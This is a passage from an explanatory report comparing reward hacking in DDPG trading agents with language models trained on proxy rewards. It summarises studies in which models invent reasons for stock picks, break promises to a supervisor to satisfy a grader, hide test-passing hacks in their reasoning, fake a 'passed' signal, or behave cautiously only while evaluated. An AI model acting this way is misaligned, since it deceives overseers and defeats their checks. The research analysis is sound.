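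Hall's proposal to train agents on the regulatory rule book is hard to apply to DDPG agents. They take only numbers as input, so a developer would have to turn each rule into a penalty or a hard limit. This is feasible for a position limit but much harder for a ban on misleading signals. The closest equivalent for such a ban is probably Byrd's spoofing recogniser, which has all the weaknesses of a proxy.

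### How close are autonomous traders?

Bank of England officials have warned about autonomous traders since at least 2024, when Hall described them as a future risk. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank did not then see a systemic risk from AI in markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten *liquidity provision*, the supply of offers to buy and sell that other traders rely on. Hall had already raised collusion and amplified shocks in 2024, citing the simulations by Dou and colleagues, so the later warning does not show that either had appeared in real markets.

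The Bank of England's official view is similar. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) states that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. The passage is about AI agents in general, and the Bank connects it mainly to cyber and operational risks. Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of such agents in systemically important functions limited, but wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

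In *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) also says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Breeden cites FMSB's review for this, so the speech does not independently confirm what FMSB's members reported. Breeden expects that this could change quickly, and raises the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. The speech also raises the idea of including public policy goals in the agents' objectives. In a DDPG agent, this would mean adding a term to the reward, giving the agent another proxy that it could exploit.

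Breeden also considers it unrealistic to keep a human in the loop for every action. This is clearly true of an execution agent that sends thousands of orders a day. If an agent proposes only one portfolio a day, a person has time to approve or reject each proposal, but they may still miss the risk if it is as well hidden as it was in Lo's second fund.

Traders expect to stay in charge for some time, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an interest in this forecast, but it fits the survey, in which few firms expected agents to execute trades within a year. Relationships matter most where traders negotiate large deals with one another, and offer little protection to someone who buys listed shares through a screen.

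Retail brokers have introduced trading agents faster than the banks. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that the broker Public began rolling out AI agents in March 2026, that Robinhood began letting customers connect agents to their accounts in May, and that Coinbase and SoFi launched similar products in June. Robinhood puts the agents in dedicated accounts, notifies customers of every trade and lets them disconnect an agent at any time. But it treats the agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit, and its customers accept all the risk of the trades.

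In June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about these products. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether current rules can apply to them. They also worried that agents trained on similar data could make the same trades at once. Until the SEC settles these questions, a customer who connects an agent has to do most of the work that a bank would divide among its developers, risk managers and compliance staff.

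## Whether the same dynamics appear in other agents trained on proxy rewards

A language model that picks stocks can be trained on the same reward as a DDPG agent, which makes it the closest comparison. Researchers have also studied language models that write code. Checking whether a high score reflects real success is much easier in coding than in stock picking.

### A language model trained on profit

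*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to pick Chinese shares from the day's news. Each input contained about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of news, market data and comment, plus one of 15 investment styles, such as sustainable dividends. The model wrote out its reasoning, then named its shares. Its reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return of the CSI 300 index.

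For each input, the model produced eight answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. This method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), has no critic, so critic exploitation cannot occur. But the reward is still noisy. Sun and colleagues write it as $r = r^* + \xi$, where $r^*$ is the part that the reasoning justifies and $\xi$ is luck. Training reinforces the whole answer, so it strengthens a bad argument that happened to pick a winner as much as a good one. The training data covered a single year, which has only about 24 non-overlapping ten-day periods. If a stock did well for most of that year, almost any argument for buying it would have earned a reward.

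To check the reasoning, a second language model acted as a judge. It compared the news about each chosen stock with the reasoning, the reasoning with the choice, and the news with the choice. The average of its three scores, $s$, lies between 0 and 1. One version of the reward added this score to profit, as $r + 2s$. Another used it to scale profit:

$$G(r,s) = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r \le 0. \end{cases}$$

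The test ran from July to October 2025 and included US shares, which none of the versions had trained on. The figures for the Qwen models are averages over five runs.

| Training reward | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.6% | 0.90 | 1.9% | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Profit only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 22.5% | 12.6% | 0.66 |
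| Profit plus score | 39.4% | 0.96 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Profit scaled by score | 37.8% | 0.97 | 0.1% | 15.3% | 0.78 |
| Market index | 17.9% | – | – | 10.4% | – |

Training on profit alone raised returns in China by five percentage points, but the model's reasoning no longer matched the news. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model memorised past winners and made up reasons for buying them. The scores fit that explanation but do not prove it. Swapping the news between days and checking whether the model still picked the same stocks would be a more direct test.

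Adding the judge brought the reasoning score back up, which is unsurprising because the score was now part of the reward. In China, the profit-only and scaled versions finished only 0.1 percentage points apart in profit. In the US, the scaled version earned 2.7 points more than the profit-only version, but with five runs each, that is only about 1.4 standard errors. The original model did better in the US than every trained version, so what the models learned from Chinese returns did not transfer, with or without the judge.

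None of these rewards measured risk, and every trained version had a lower Sharpe ratio than the index in both markets. In China, their largest drawdowns were 11% to 12%, compared with 4% for the index.

The scaled reward encourages risk. At a reasoning score of 0.97, it multiplies gains by 1.47 and losses by only 1.03. A stock that is equally likely to beat or trail the index by 5% earns an average reward of 1.1%, and one that is equally likely to beat or trail it by 10% earns 2.2%. A model whose reasoning already scores well can therefore earn a higher reward by picking more volatile stocks. The results don't show whether this happened, since the version that simply added the score had an equally large drawdown.

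Sun and colleagues found a different problem when they multiplied profit by the score, as $r \times s$. A low score then reduces the penalty for a loss. The average score was 0.71 on profitable picks and 0.58 on losing ones, which they interpret as the model evading penalties. But the model writes its reasoning before the result is available, so it would have to partly predict which picks would lose to do this. Another possible explanation is that poorly supported picks lose more often.

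In *Trading-R1* (2025), Xiao, Sun and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning to train a language model to reason about trades, with a curriculum to order the training. Sun and colleagues describe that system as largely driven by outcomes, which would give it the same weakness as their profit-only version. They did not test it on their data, so it is unclear which of the two systems trades better.

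Whether the profit-only model hacked its reward depends on what its owner wanted. Training clearly left an owner who needed honest reasons for each trade worse off, but it helped one who wanted only high returns in China. The weak US results look more like ordinary failure on unfamiliar data than reward hacking. A DDPG agent gives no reasons for its trades, so it cannot give false ones, but it can also hold a stock only because that stock did well by chance in the training data.

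### Following a slope or reasoning about a grader

A DDPG actor finds an exploit by following the critic's gradient, which requires no concept of reward. A language model can likewise learn an exploit simply because training reinforced it, but it can also work out what its evaluator rewards and act accordingly.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) calls this second route *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. A coding model seeks reward without hacking it if it declines to fake its test results only because it expects the grader to notice. By this definition, a DDPG trader can hack its reward but cannot seek it.

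Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it looks like good behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task whatever the consequences and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. Any difference between the copies' choices shows whether the model follows the preferences of the grader or those of the company leaders.

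The models were checkpoints (saved versions from different stages) of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues generally measure such gaps in log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$ for a rate $R$, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In 14 other coding tests, the models chose between neutral styles, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, they increasingly chose the grader's preferred style as training went on, while their preferences between users, OpenAI's leaders and other authorities changed little.

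A different model, gpt-oss-120b, moved towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average. A version of it trained to cheat on tests moved by 86 points. Training a model to hack its reward may therefore also make it seek reward more, even though reward hacking and reward-seeking are distinct.

Reward-seeking may not be a universal effect of this kind of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. It probably differs from the original model in many ways, including the amount and variety of training, so the failed replication doesn't reveal what causes reward-seeking.

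*Physics of RL*, a post built around a mathematical toy model, offers the plausible hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

If training consists of 10,000 episodes in a single environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward in all of them. If the episodes are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can earn a reward in only 100 episodes, while reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards, can earn one in all 10,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The boundary of the region where it prevails is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires increasing the variety by roughly the same factor.

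Testing such a hypothesis on real models requires a way to measure what training selects for. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes how strongly different training pressures make a behaviour more common. Apollo's researchers checked the framework on several models and training set-ups.

A DDPG portfolio agent trains in one environment with one reward, and its inputs include prices and holdings but nothing about its evaluator. If the developer replaced portfolio return with the Sharpe ratio without retraining the agent, the agent would choose the same portfolios.

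DDPG agents are easier to test than language models in one respect, because the actor chooses the same weights in shadow trading as in a live account when given the same inputs. Højmark and colleagues show examples of language models recognising an evaluation as a test and choosing the answer it seemed to call for. A language model that trades could likewise hold a cautious portfolio during a trial because it expects a review, then switch to a riskier one later.

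Unlike a DDPG agent, a language model writes down its reasoning, but the reasoning may leave out the exploit. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on coding tasks with an evaluator that the models could fool. Two of the models wrote reasoning that hid or disguised nearly all their hacks.

Language models can also start with knowledge of an exploit. The models in that experiment had read documents about the testing software before their reinforcement learning began. A DDPG agent has to come across an exploit by making small random changes to its portfolio, whereas a language model has probably read about selling puts and pushing up closing prices. Sun and colleagues' results don't show whether a language model would use that knowledge.

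### When the proxy rises and the objective falls

In *reward overoptimisation*, training at first improves both the proxy and the true objective, but beyond some point the proxy keeps rising while the objective falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train language models against a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its outputs. As they optimised answers against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell.

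They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model with a distance $d$, the square root of a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When they simply generated many answers and kept the one the proxy rated highest, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With reinforcement learning, $\ln d$ replaced the $d$ inside the brackets.

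An agent trained on simple return can follow the same curve. In the earlier leverage example, the reward is $0.06L$ at leverage $L$, and growth above cash is

$$g(L) = L\,(0.06 - 0.02L).$$

This is the first formula with leverage in place of distance. If the original policy holds cash on average and varies its leverage by random noise of fixed size, $L$ is exactly proportional to $d$. Growth peaks at a leverage of 1.5, and as training raises leverage past that point, the reward keeps rising while growth falls. An agent that cannot borrow has to stop at 1, before the peak. But if the fund's true excess return is 3% instead of 6%, the peak is at 0.75, and even that agent can go past it.

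More recent experiments on language models show the gap between proxy and objective, but not always the peak. Hu and colleagues gave four models instructions that described three ways to fool the evaluator, and the pass rate rose during training in all four. Under a stricter evaluator that blocked these tricks, the pass rate stayed near zero. The models were hacking their reward, but their true score was already too low to fall much. Sun and colleagues report results only for the original and the fully trained models, so their study could not reveal a peak in between.

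None of the DDPG trading studies described earlier tracked both the reward and a separate measure of the owner's objective through training, so there is no direct evidence of this curve in a portfolio agent. Chaouki and colleagues' agents got slightly worse later in training, but their reward fell too.

A developer could look for the curve by saving the agent at regular intervals and calculating each version's reward on the training dates, its reward on new dates, and the owner's measure on the new dates. If only the training reward keeps rising, the agent is probably fitting noise. If both rewards rise while the owner's measure falls, the agent is hacking its reward.

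Finding the peak would be harder than it was for Gao and colleagues, who could generate and score as many answers as they needed. A trading developer cannot generate more real market history, and a year of new prices leaves a standard error of about 1 on the Sharpe ratio. Risk is much quicker to measure. After 250 days, the standard error of an estimated volatility of 20% is about 0.9 percentage points, so a rise to 30% would be obvious. If the owner's objective includes a limit on risk, the developer may see the agent diverge from that objective years before they could detect a problem from its returns.

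### What carries over to trading

All these training methods reinforce whatever raised the measured reward, whether or not the developer intended it. Shihab and colleagues tested five algorithms on games, navigation and simulated robots, including SAC, the one most closely related to DDPG. In their controlled experiments, how closely the reward matched the true objective strongly affected how often hacking occurred. They did not test trading agents.

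The clearest parallel is the exploitation of a faulty evaluator. One of the tricks in Hu and colleagues' experiment was to end the test program early with a signal that everything had passed. A trading agent that profits from impossible fills at the closing price does much the same thing. In both cases, the developer can expose the exploit by running the agent's output through a stricter evaluator not used in training.

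Hidden tail losses also have a counterpart in coding models, but the incentive to accept them is probably stronger in trading. A coding model can pass every test with a program that fails on some rare input, just as a trader can look skilled until a crash. The coding model usually gains little from leaving the flaw in beyond a simpler program, whereas the trader earns a premium every month for taking the risk. Sun and colleagues' test could not have detected such a strategy, because the Chinese index never fell more than 4.2% from its peak during the four months tested.

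Trading returns are noisy, which weakens the comparison. A program that fools a faulty evaluator will normally fool it every time, and Hu and colleagues' models learned to do so within 500 training steps. A trading agent needs thousands of days to detect a small advantage, so it may never find a subtle exploit. It could still find exploits with large or regular gains, such as pushing up the price of shares it already holds.

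Adding a steadier term to the reward can make hacking easier, because the agent will probably learn that term first. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, adding the judge changed the reasoning score far more than the returns. They acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to fool the judge. Adding a similar score to a DDPG agent's reward would probably carry the same risk.

Market reactions also limit some trading exploits, whereas a trick that fools a coding test keeps working until someone fixes the test. If a trading pattern is worth 0.3% per trade before market impact, then at the costs in the earlier square-root example, an order for 1% of the day's volume makes a profit and one for 4% loses money. Other traders may also notice the pattern and compete the profit away. But these reactions only limit exploits that depend on trading at good prices. They do not stop an agent from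 taking too much leverage or selling the equivalent of crash insurance, and an agent that marks up its own holdings benefits from moving the price.

The last difference is that a live trading agent earns and loses real money. This gives its owner and the people it trades against a reason to investigate, whereas a false pass on a coding test may cost nobody anything at first. The algorithm works the same way in both cases because it only receives a number. A frozen agent does not learn from its live losses, and it learned its strategy in a simulator where nobody lost money.
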